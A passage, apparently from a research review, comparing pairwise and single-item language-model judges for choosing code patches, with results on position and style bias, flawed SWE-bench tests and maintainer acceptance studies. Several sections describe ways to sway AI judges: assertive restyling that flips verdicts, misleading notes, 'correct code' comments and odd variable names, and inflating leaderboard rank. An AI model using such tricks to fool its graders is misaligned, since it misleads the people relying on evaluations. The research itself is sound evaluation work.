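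GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three chatbots differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21–23% in every case, close to the 25% expected from a judge that picks the winner of each pair at random. In Guan and Du's tests of newer models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had non-transitive preferences on 2–11% of sets of three answers, depending on the question they were asked.

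Xu and colleagues found that most of these circles disappeared when they averaged over many instructions, and they found none among the chatbots' overall win rates. But the choice of baseline still changed the ranking of close competitors. GPT-4o ranked above an earlier GPT-4 model when the baseline was Llama-3-70B, and below it when the baseline was Claude 3 Opus.

Xu and colleagues found that position bias causes some of the circular preferences, but not all. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that six prompt templates had limited success in reducing them. Xu and colleagues instead recommend running a round-robin and using the Bradley-Terry model to turn the results into ratings. Compared with a fixed baseline, this raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%.

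A full round-robin takes many comparisons to keep a leaderboard current, because every new chatbot has to face all the others. Xu and colleagues propose a method that needs fewer comparisons and works like a binary search. The newcomer faces an opponent, the method updates the newcomer's rating, and the next opponent is one near its new position. With 20 chatbots on the list, the newcomer faces five opponents instead of 20, and the results are nearly the same.

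When patches either pass or fail the hidden tests, a circle of preferences among working patches does no harm, because any of them resolves the issue. A circle that includes both working and broken patches can occur only if the judge prefers a broken patch to a working one at least once. If the judge never makes that mistake, a working incumbent can lose only to another working patch, whatever order they arrive in.

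### Comparing what programs do

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen argue that comparing two whole programs is still too hard for language models. Their system, ExPairT-LLM, runs the programs and has the judge compare the outputs instead.

One of their examples is a function that should return the length of a string. Of four candidate programs, one is correct, one always returns 6, and the other two return a number that is too small. The system runs all four on "Banana" and groups them by output. The correct program and the one that always returns 6 fall into the same group, because "Banana" has six letters.

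The judge then compares the groups in a Copeland round-robin, choosing the output that better suits the task in each pairing. The group with output 6 wins. Next, the system asks the judge whether the programs in that group are equivalent and, if they aren't, asks for an input that separates them. The judge suggests "Apple", and running both programs on it confirms that they differ. A final comparison between outputs 5 and 6 leaves the correct program.

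Grouping saves many comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, each pool had 25 programs and 300 possible pairs. With OpenAI's o1-mini as the judge, the system needed an average of 16 output comparisons and 10 equivalence questions. The judge was right in 87% of its output comparisons on pools from one code-writing model and 96% on pools from another.

Across 11 combinations of data set and code-writing model, ExPairT-LLM chose a correct program 13 percentage points more often than B4, a method that selects programs by how well they agree with generated tests. The comparisons account for much of ExPairT-LLM's accuracy. When Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen kept the equivalence questions but chose the largest group instead of holding a tournament, accuracy on HumanEval fell by 24.6 points. Removing the equivalence questions lowered accuracy by 7.7 points.

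These figures exclude tasks on which all the programs were right or all were wrong, so they measure how well the system chooses when the choice matters, not how often it would submit a broken program in normal use. Neither ablation tested a tournament in which the judge reads the source code, so the results don't establish how much comparing outputs helps.

The method requires programs that take an input, return an output and have no other effects. Many patches don't meet this requirement, because they change how a large project stores data, draws a chart or handles an error. A similar system for patches would have to build a test that makes the two versions of the project behave differently, then ask the judge which behaviour is correct, given the bug report.

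### Comparing one aspect at a time

Guan and Du also use a knockout, but with five judges comparing each pair of answers. Each judge considers a different aspect, such as mistakes, logical soundness or the use of subject knowledge. The answer with more votes advances, and the system breaks ties at random.

They also ran knockouts in which the judge answered the general question "which solution is better?" five times, to find out whether the aspects help or whether five votes are just better than one. In another test, each judge used the same aspects to approve or reject one answer at a time. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when GPT-5.2 wrote eight answers and GPT-5-mini judged them. HMMT is a mathematics competition, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of hard questions from many academic fields.

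| Task | General comparison, five votes | Yes/no verdicts by aspect | Comparison by aspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 69.3 | 78.0 | 82.7 |
| HMMT mathematics | 31.2 | 36.6 | 39.8 |
| HLE | 11.0 | 12.7 | 15.0 |
| Legal chess moves | 61.7 | 62.0 | 70.0 |

Comparing two answers aspect by aspect did best on all four tasks, but judging one answer at a time with a yes/no verdict on each aspect also beat the general comparison on all four. The choice of questions can therefore matter more than whether the judge sees one answer or two. Repeating the general comparison added little. On AIME, using five votes instead of one raised the share of problems solved from 66.7% to 69.3%.

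Guan and Du did not test code, so it is unknown whether the gains would carry over to patches. Suitable aspects might include whether a patch fixes the cause of the bug, breaks existing behaviour or handles unusual inputs. Sunkaraneni and colleagues' comparator already covers the first two, but in a single call that returns one verdict.

Judging aspects separately also lets users change what counts as better. Guan and Du added a judge that preferred concise answers and gave its vote three times the normal weight. The chosen AIME solutions became 13–16% shorter, and the number of correct ones fell by at most three. A maintainer who values small patches could weight the votes similarly.

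With five aspects and both presentation orders, a knockout of eight answers takes 70 calls, compared with 40 for the yes/no verdicts. Each call also contains two answers instead of one, so Guan and Du estimate that their method processes up to about four times as much text.

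## Where does pairwise comparison do worse than single-item scoring?

A judge that sees two answers side by side notices smaller differences between them, including ones unrelated to correctness, such as tone, length and polish. In several experiments, this made pairwise comparison less reliable than single-item scoring. Most of these experiments tested judges from 2025 or earlier on chatbot answers rather than patches.

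### Human ratings of code

In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested judges on three tasks: translating code into another programming language, writing a function from a description, and summarising code. For each task, they collected three responses to each of 50 instructions, from models drawn at random from a set of 12. Two people who knew the languages scored all 450 responses from 1 to 5, considering readability and good style as well as whether the response did what the instruction asked.

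When GPT-4o scored responses one at a time, its scores correlated with the average human score at 0.79 for translation, 0.57 for writing functions and 0.23 for summaries. The two people's scores correlated with each other at 0.86, 0.80 and 0.74, so GPT-4o came close to human agreement only on translation.

The comparison test used the same responses, arranged into 150 pairs per task. The judge saw each pair in both orders and could choose either response or declare a tie. The correct label was a tie if the average human scores differed by less than half a point, as they did for about a third of pairs. GPT-4o matched the label on 57% of translation pairs, 49% of function pairs and 25% of summary pairs. Guessing would give 33%. Wang and colleagues call the accuracy disappointing, report that verdicts often changed with the order, and advise developers to prefer individual scoring.

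These figures don't show which format is better, because they measure different things. The correlations cover all 50 instructions, so they partly reflect differences between instructions, as in Landesberg's chatbot data. Those differences don't raise scores on the comparison test, which also penalises a judge for choosing between responses that people rated almost equally. A judge that ranked every untied pair correctly but never declared a tie would score about 67%.

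The number of ties probably affected the results. One method had GPT-4o compare each pair 20 times and averaged the verdicts. Wang and colleagues set its threshold so that about a third of pairs came out as ties, the same share as in the human labels. Accuracy on translation rose from 57% to 65%, and some of that gain may come from matching the human tie rate more closely.

The finding about order is doubtful. Wang and colleagues report that this method's verdicts in the two orders agreed on only 17% of translation pairs, which is impossible if accuracy was 65%. When two verdicts on a pair differ, at most one can be right, so accuracy could be no higher than 17 + ½ × 83, or about 59%. The 17% may instead be how often the judge chose the same position, such as "first", in both orders. A low figure would then mean that order had little effect.

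In CodeJudgeBench, by contrast, comparison beat scoring for all ten judges that used both formats. Its tests determine which program is correct, and a comparison cannot end in a tie. Wang and colleagues' labels come from human ratings of overall quality, and many of their pairs differ only slightly. Their best judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5, date from 2024 and do not reason at length, whereas most of the ten CodeJudgeBench judges do. CodeJudgeBench is therefore the better guide to choosing a patch that passes hidden tests, while the human ratings are more relevant to choosing the more readable of two working patches.

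### Answers built to look good and fail

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, provide more direct evidence against comparison because they measured both formats against the same human preferences. They used 1,131 human judgments on pairs of ordinary chatbot answers from MT-Bench, plus 319 deceptive pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial. In each deceptive pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other reads well but does something else. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

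| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparison | Deceptive pairs, scoring | Deceptive pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

All four judges did worse on deceptive pairs when they compared the two answers than when they scored each one separately. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the deceptive answer almost two-thirds of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The drop was much smaller for GPT-4o, the strongest judge, which got only six more pairs wrong by comparing than by scoring. That difference could be due to chance.

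The results for ordinary pairs exaggerate the advantage of comparison, because the scores were whole numbers and could tie. On another 358 ordinary pairs, Jeong and colleagues weighted each possible score by its probability and took the average, as they had for the deceptive pairs. Comparison still did better for all four judges, but by only 4 to 12 points.

When Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that language models gave for wrong pairwise verdicts, 64 correctly described the weaknesses of the answer the model had chosen. In one case, the task was to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer described a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room, and the other listed many uses of AI in fields such as medicine and finance. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the list because it was broader, although the task required only one example. A model judging code might also choose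 a patch that changes far more code than the bug requires.

### How often restyling changes the verdict

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily style could reverse a verdict. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to leave the facts and any errors unchanged. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

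Across four judges, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases under pairwise comparison and 9% under single-item scoring. The three styles had almost equal effects. Larger judges were no more resistant. Llama-3.3-70B flipped 38% of its pairwise preferences, and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B flipped 33%.

A low flip rate doesn't prove that a judge is accurate, since a judge that gave every answer full marks would never flip. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 400 prompts whose formatting rules a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. For each prompt, one answer followed all three rules and the other broke at least one. When the faulty answer had an assertive tone, pairwise comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules. The accuracy of single-item scoring barely changed.

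Some pairs in the same test contained two answers that both followed every rule, so the correct verdict was a tie. Judges scoring the answers individually gave both the same score 85–93% of the time, but judges comparing them directly declared a tie only 2–7% of the time. This matters when a new patch has to beat the current one to replace it, because a project could keep replacing good patches with others that are no better.

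Style can also distort rankings of whole systems. When Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots in an assertive tone, the chatbots rose sharply in a ranking based on Llama-3.3-70B's comparisons, while a ranking based on its scores changed less. A developer could therefore improve a model's position on a comparison-based leaderboard without making its answers better.

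### Why style counts for more side by side

Jeong and colleagues compare the judge to an interviewer who picks the engineer who speaks more fluently over the one with stronger technical skills. They cite psychological studies from the 1970s in which people who compared options directly often relied on superficial features instead of examining each option fully. A judge that sees one answer at a time can compare it only with the instruction.

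Sensitivity to small differences could explain both the strengths and the weaknesses of pairwise comparison. Suppose a judge's impression of a patch is its estimate of correctness plus a small bonus for polish. The judge rates two patches 8.2 for correctness, but one is more polished and gets an extra 0.2. If the judge scores each patch alone and rounds to a whole number, both get an 8, but if it compares them side by side, it picks the more polished one. If the 0.2 came from a real difference in correctness, the same sensitivity would help the judge choose correctly.

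This bias makes selection worse than breaking ties at random if wrong patches tend to be more polished than right ones. If both are equally likely to be polished, choosing by polish between patches that otherwise seem equal is right half the time, the same as choosing at random. The deceptive pairs and restyled answers were designed to make the wrong answer more polished, so their results show how badly comparison can fail, but not how often it fails on ordinary patches.

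A strong preference for polish can also outweigh a fault that the judge has already found. That would explain the 64 accurate explanations in Jeong and colleagues' sample.

### Notes, comments and variable names in code

Zhao and colleagues tested a similar effect on code. They left the programs in CodeJudgeBench unchanged and added notes about them to the prompt. One pair of notes described the first program as a refined revision, edited for clarity and correctness, and the second as the original draft.

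The table shows results for code repairs, in per cent. Each figure averages over pairs where the correct program came first and pairs where it came second, so a judge unaffected by notes or order would choose the first program half the time.

| Note about the first program | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose it | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B accuracy | Qwen3-4B chose it | Qwen3-4B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 58 | 47 | 77 |
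| Follows an expert handbook | 78 | 55 | 53 | 76 |
| Refined revision | 84 | 54 | 58 | 76 |
| Confident tone | 90 | 53 | 55 | 79 |
| Long and detailed | 45 | 56 | 44 | 75 |

When comparing two programs, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the one labeled "confident" 90% of the time, almost regardless of the code. Its accuracy was 93% when the right program had the label and 13% when the wrong one did. Because the two cases were equally common, its average accuracy fell by only about five points. The labels had much less influence on Qwen3-4B, the more accurate judge.

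Both judges were less likely to choose a program when it was described as long, whereas researchers often find that chatbot judges prefer long answers. But the programs hadn't been made any longer, so this doesn't show how judges treat code that really is long.

Zhao and colleagues found similar shifts with a stronger GPT judge, although they report only cases where the note was about the right program. Describing that program as refined raised accuracy on repairs from 83% to 93%, and describing it as long lowered it to 78%.

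This kind of influence can also affect judges that see one program at a time. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected correct and incorrect programs in five languages from beginners' programming contests. They removed all comments, then altered each program without changing what it did. The judges marked each version correct or incorrect. The table shows the percentage of Python programs they marked correct.

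| Version of the program | GPT-4o: right; wrong | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: right; wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85; 37 | 64; 19 |
| With the comment "correct code" | 92; 49 | 83; 35 |
| With comments describing a different task | 61; 18 | 49; 15 |
| With random 24-letter variable names | 87; 45 | 73; 31 |

A two-word comment made both judges accept more programs, whether right or wrong. Comments that misdescribed the task made them reject more. Meaningless variable names also led both judges to accept more wrong programs. Unused functions had less consistent effects.

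As with the notes, how much a "correct code" comment harms selection depends on which programs have it. Measured by the critic edge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones about equally well whether none had the comment (0.22) or all did (0.24). If only the incorrect programs had it, the edge would fall to ½ × (0.64 − 0.35), or about 0.15.

Length can also sway single-item scores. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o gave a step-by-step code summary 5 out of 5, while the human average was 2.75 because the summary included far too much detail.

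Style bias therefore occurs in both formats. Zhao and colleagues tested only comparisons, and Moon and colleagues tested only single verdicts, with different judges and different cues, so their results can't show which format biases code judges more. The evidence that comparison makes the bias worse comes from general text rather than code.

### When the judge prefers the wrong thing

A judge can also do harm when none of the answers are deceptive, if it prefers something other than what the task requires. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found this on CommonGen, where a model has to write a sentence that includes a given set of words. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote five answers to each of 992 tasks and then judged them. An answer counted as correct only if it included every required word.

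Pairwise comparison did worse than using no judge at all. It succeeded on 72.7% of tasks, while simply taking the first answer succeeded on 80.5%. The difference is about 77 tasks, far too large a gap to be chance. Choosing by critics' verdicts succeeded on 80.7% of tasks, but using critics followed by comparison succeeded on only 73.0%.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues conclude that the comparator's preferences did not match the requirement. The comparator may have favoured sentences that sounded more natural even when they left out a required word. The critics got only two more tasks right than the first answer did, so their advantage was mostly that they did not make the results worse. A simple word check would have been more accurate than either method.

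Repeating the comparison doesn't help when the judge is wrong more often than right. If each vote is right 45% of the time, a majority of 15 independent votes is right only 35% of the time.

CommonGen was an exception in this experiment. On the other four tasks, which covered planning, instruction following and everyday reasoning, critics and comparators had success rates within about half a point of each other. The closest parallel with patches is the Gemma pool, where comparison did no better than taking the first patch.

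### Do the proposed remedies work?

Jeong and colleagues propose PREPAIR, a method in which the judge writes a short assessment of each answer in a separate call, then uses both assessments to choose a winner. The table shows percentage accuracy on the deceptive pairs.

| Judge | Scoring | Comparison | Both assessed in one call, then compared | Each assessed alone, then compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
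| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 37.6 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 68.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 86.2 |

For the three weaker judges, most of the improvement came from assessing each answer separately. Writing the same assessments with both answers visible hardly helped. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were still slightly more accurate with plain scoring.

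On ordinary pairs, the method lowered accuracy by about three points for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 and barely changed it for the other two models. It needs extra calls, but a system can reuse each assessment, so eight patches would need only eight assessments. Jeong and colleagues did not test the method on patches.

Another approach is to tell the judge what to ignore. Sunkaraneni and colleagues instruct their comparator not to prefer a patch for its effort, ambition or appearance, or because it makes more changes or seems more thorough. They tell it to favour the patch that resolves the issue with the least change. They don't compare this prompt with one that lacks these instructions, so their results don't show whether the instructions help.

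In a formatting test, Tripathi and colleagues told judges to assess only the formatting rules and to ignore length. The smaller judges still often preferred the wordier answer, which suggests that such instructions are not enough.

A preference for small patches could also introduce a new bias, since the narrower fix can be wrong, as it was for the draggable-legend bug. But on the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B pool, comparison with this prompt did far better than always choosing the shortest patch, so the judge was not choosing by size alone.

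Moon and colleagues had judges write test cases before giving a verdict on a program, but superficial changes to the code still swayed the judges. They did not run the tests, whose results would not have depended on comments or variable names.

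## Do passing tests show that maintainers would accept a patch?

Most experiments on judging patches use hidden tests to decide which patches are correct, so a judge is marked right for choosing a patch that passes them even if no maintainer would merge it. In March 2026 the research organisation METR published a study in which maintainers reviewed AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

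### How the maintainers reviewed patches

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches were written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, including 265 that had passed the hidden tests and 31 that had failed.

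The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub and either accepted it or requested changes. They also rated its progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch, although its style may sometimes have given this away. The maintainers never saw two patches for the same issue in one batch, so they graded each patch on its own. In later batches they had already seen other fixes for the same issues, but this had no measurable effect on acceptance.

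The reviews differed from normal practice in two ways. The maintainers could not use continuous integration, the automated checks a project runs on each pull request, so METR told them the patches had passed a test-based grader. METR also asked them to ignore whether a patch added tests, which made the standard easier for the models to meet.

Maintainers refused some passing patches because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or did not properly fix the issue. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing patches did not fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 had more patches whose only problem was code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on that. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the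 Anthropic models.

### What the human baseline does to the result

METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 32 of them (68%). On average, they rated the patches about 90% of the way to mergeable.

METR treats 68% as the most that any author could expect from these reviewers, and rescales each model's result accordingly:

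adjusted acceptance = raw acceptance / 0.68

If maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted acceptance rate is 50%. Patches that failed the tests count as rejected. The test pass rate needs no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

Averaged over the five models, the test-based score was 34.9 percentage points higher than raw acceptance and 24.2 points higher than adjusted acceptance, so the adjustment added 10.7 points. The adjustment divides raw acceptance by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Raw acceptance must therefore have been about 23%.

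| Measure | Share of tasks (%) | Share of test-passing patches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch passes the tests | 58 | 100 |
| Maintainer accepts, adjusted | 33 | 58 |
| Maintainer accepts, raw | 23 | 39 |

Maintainers therefore refused about 61% of test-passing patches, or 42% after the adjustment, which METR describes as roughly half.

The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so its 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way. METR leaves this uncertainty out of its error estimates. The adjusted gap would shrink to about 16 points if the true baseline were 55% and widen to about 30 if it were 81%, but it is substantial in either case.

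The adjustment also assumes that maintainers' only mistake is rejecting good patches. If they also accepted 10% of the patches that don't deserve merging, about 51% of test-passing patches would be mergeable, instead of 58%.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the Sphinx patches and another reviewed all the pytest ones, so it's impossible to tell whether the gaps for those two projects reflect the projects' standards or how strict each reviewer was.

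METR does not regard the result as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review, and better prompting might fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, and later ones may do better. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores did, but this trend is weak and mostly disappears when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release.

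### Why a maintainer's verdict is unstable

Maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way to mergeable but accepted only 68%, so they must have refused at least eight patches that they considered nearly ready. Much of the disagreement with the original merge decisions seems to be about how good a patch must be to merge.

Suppose two maintainers both rate one patch at 85% and another at 92%. If one maintainer merges anything above 80% and the other requires 90%, they disagree about whether to merge the first patch, but both prefer the second. Maintainers' comparisons might therefore be more consistent than their verdicts on single patches. But METR did not ask for comparisons. Maintainers can also disagree about which patch is better, for example if one values a small change and the other thorough error handling.

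Disagreement is common in ordinary code review too. In *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores*, Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues (2021) examined 49,694 reviews from OpenStack and Qt, two large software communities in which several people can vote on a patch. Between 15% and 37% of the patch revisions drew both positive and negative votes. When the opposing votes were equally strong, the projects still accepted the patch 71% of the time on average, and more often if the negative votes came first. Some of the most disputed patches were rejected because of release plans or because someone else was working on the same problem, in which case the rejection may only mean that the project preferred another patch.

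Reviewers also change their minds. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018), eight developers re-examined patches on which they had disagreed with the majority, and five changed their verdict.

This instability limits how well any judge can score against maintainers' accept/refuse decisions. Suppose half of a set of patches deserve merging, and maintainers accept 68% of those and none of the rest. A judge that was right about every patch would agree with the maintainers on only 84% of the set, because the other 16% are good patches that they refused.

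The same limit applies when a judge compares an accepted patch with a refused one, because about 24% of the refused patches would also deserve merging. A perfect judge could only guess on those pairs, so its accuracy would be 88% and its comparator edge 0.38 instead of 0.50. The critic edge has the same ceiling. Noise in maintainers' decisions makes both formats look worse without favouring either, and a judge that matches 80% of those decisions could be scoring close to the maximum possible.

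### Tests that are too weak or too strict

Hidden tests are more consistent than maintainers, but they sometimes pass bad patches and fail good ones. In one SWE-bench task, SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes a patch that removes the error even when a coordinate really is imaginary. The patch passes the tests because they don't cover that case.

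Two projects added stronger tests to find out how common this is. *UTBoost* (2025) found 169 wrong patches that had counted as passing on SWE-bench Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite. Correcting the results changed 11 of 45 places on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of 44 on the Lite leaderboard. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and about 20% of the passing patches by the top 30 agents then failed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

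Tests can also reject patches that work. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of them, or 59.4%:

| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of one particular solution | 49 | 35.5 |
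| Tests check behaviour that the task never mentions | 26 | 18.8 |
| Other problems | 7 | 5.1 |

In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a working patch fails if it gives the function a different name. In a SymPy task, the original pull request fixed three issues and the tests check all three, but the model receives only one of them.

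OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even so, the 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the full 500, more than Epoch AI's estimate of 5–10%. Flawed tests may also explain some of the 105 tasks on which none of the eight GPT-5.4 nano patches passed. If so, the oracle rate of 79.0% understates how often that pool contained a working patch. This kind of error was less common in METR's small check, in which maintainers reviewed patches for 27 issues that had failed the tests and found valid patches for only one issue.

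OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks. In either comparative or absolute grading, a judge with the same knowledge might recognise a patch that resembles the original fix without working out whether the patch is correct.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. A review assisted by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The engineers named tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. If 30% of tasks are broken, the best score of 80.3% must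 count broken tasks as solved, and these make up at least a tenth of all tasks.

SWE-bench Verified is still in use despite its flaws, and Epoch AI continues to run 484 of its tasks.

### Merge decisions reflect more than the code

Researchers could check a model's judgments against real merge decisions instead of test results. Merge decisions reflect the standard a contribution actually has to meet, but they also depend on who submits the patch and to which project.

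Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 pull requests in which coding agents tried to make software run faster or use fewer resources. Projects merged 57% of those they had decided on. The best predictor of a merge was the share of earlier agent pull requests the project had merged. Projects that had merged at most 40% accepted 33% of the new ones, while those that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. Once Qi and colleagues accounted for which agent wrote the patch, the kind of inefficiency, the presence of tests and any attached speed measurements did not distinguish merged patches from refused ones. Projects more often merged patches that replaced or removed code than patches that mostly added it.

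One case comes close to a controlled experiment. The agent Devin submitted a pull request deleting two lines from the project crewAI. Nobody approved it, and Devin closed it for inactivity eight days later. Four weeks after that, a human developer submitted the same deletion. A colleague approved it within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

Earlier studies also linked acceptance to who submitted the pull request. Qi and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Tsay and colleagues of 659,501 pull requests, in which an author's past dealings with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. They also cite a 2021 study by Wyrich and colleagues, in which projects merged 37% of pull requests by bots and 73% of those by people. More recently, *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026)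 found that maintainers sometimes close a pull request saying only that it looks AI-generated, and more often give no reason. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers and found them less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation than human-written ones, even when both had passed the automated checks.

A merge doesn't guarantee that a patch works, either. Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged patches, chosen partly because they were easy to test. Only 18 delivered the intended improvement, and 14 changed the software's behaviour on inputs that their own tests did not cover.

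Merge rates can mislead when researchers pool them across projects. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), 71% of pull requests came from projects that merge at least 85% of what they receive, and 14% came from projects that merge less than 30%. A judge could therefore seem accurate just by recognising the project. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) found that developers merged pull requests naming Claude Opus 4.8 more often than those naming Claude Fable 5, by 2.6 percentage points. Among pull requests from the same developer in the same project, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

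Pairing a merged patch with a refused one from the same project removes much of this distortion. Qi and colleagues assembled 40 such pairs, with both patches in each pair written by the same agent, and asked a Claude Opus model which patch it would merge. It chose the merged one in 33 pairs, more than it would have by going on patch size or the share of deleted lines. The two patches in a pair addressed different problems, and the judge may have seen the outcomes in its training data. Some merged patches may also have looked better because their authors had already revised them after review. Qi and colleagues did not have the judge score the patches separately, so the result doesn't show whether comparison helped.

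Another way to reduce the noise is to have maintainers write down their standard before they see any patches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark by Cognition, the company behind Devin. Maintainers of 36 projects set the requirements a patch must meet to be mergeable. One task asks for a helper function that handles every warning a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, so a test of its output would pass. The patch fails the maintainer's criteria because if someone later changed where the helper sends its text, only the first line of the warning would go to the new destination.

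FrontierCode grades each patch alone but checks its quality criteria by comparing solutions. It argues that looking at one solution at a time can't show whether a set of criteria gives better solutions higher scores.

### Which results depend on the answer key?

Some findings about the two formats don't depend on whether a patch passes its tests or whether maintainers would accept it. Judges give many patches the same score, and their comparisons sometimes change when the patches are presented in a different order. The problems with SWE-bench also affect the results on contest programs less, because a contest problem fully specifies the required output and its tests don't depend on a project's internal function names.

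For patches to real projects, test errors that affect both formats equally would usually shrink a difference between the formats without reversing it. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, patches chosen by comparison resolved 100 issues and patches chosen by scoring resolved 85. If 20% of the passing patches in each group were wrong, the totals would be 80 and 68, and comparison would still lead by 12. But if 25% were wrong in the comparison group and 15% in the scoring group, the lead would fall to about three. Nobody has measured those error rates separately.

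The same caution applies to gains from selection. On the GPT-5.4 nano pool, Sunkaraneni and colleagues' selector resolved 47 more tasks than a single attempt. If maintainers would accept 58% of passing patches both with and without selection, the gain would be about 27 mergeable patches. It could be larger if the judge also favours cleaner code, or smaller if the judge favours patches that look thorough but add unnecessary code.

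No one has tested whether comparison or scoring is better at finding the patch a maintainer would merge. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) provides suitable data from Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics. It contains 3,687 pairs, each with the version of a contribution that maintainers merged and an earlier version that also passed the automated build. Two small models that scored the versions separately gave the merged one the higher score 51% and 49% of the time, no better than chance. Xie and colleagues did not have any model compare the two versions side by side.

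A stronger judge, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, also graded single versions drawn from the whole collection. It approved 92% of the merged versions and about 83% of the others, a critic edge of only 0.05. Its numerical scores had a somewhat larger edge of 0.11.

A judge trained on test results can't determine whether a patch is good enough to merge. When SWE-RM gives a patch a score of 0.9, the patch has roughly a 90% chance of passing the tests. In METR's adjusted figures, maintainers accepted an average of 58% of passing patches. If that rate holds for patches that score 0.9, each has only about a 52% chance of being mergeable. A project that wanted to reject patches below a minimum score would have to base that minimum on its own maintainers' decisions.

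## Do language model judges agree with human reviewers?

Researchers have checked language model judges against human reviewers' choices between programs, their decisions on whether a patch is valid, and their comments on pull requests. The choices between programs seem to be the only case where researchers tested single-item scoring and pairwise comparison against the same human labels and measured agreement in the same way for both. Wang and colleagues compared both formats with human ratings of code, but measured agreement differently for each.

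### Predicting which program people prefer

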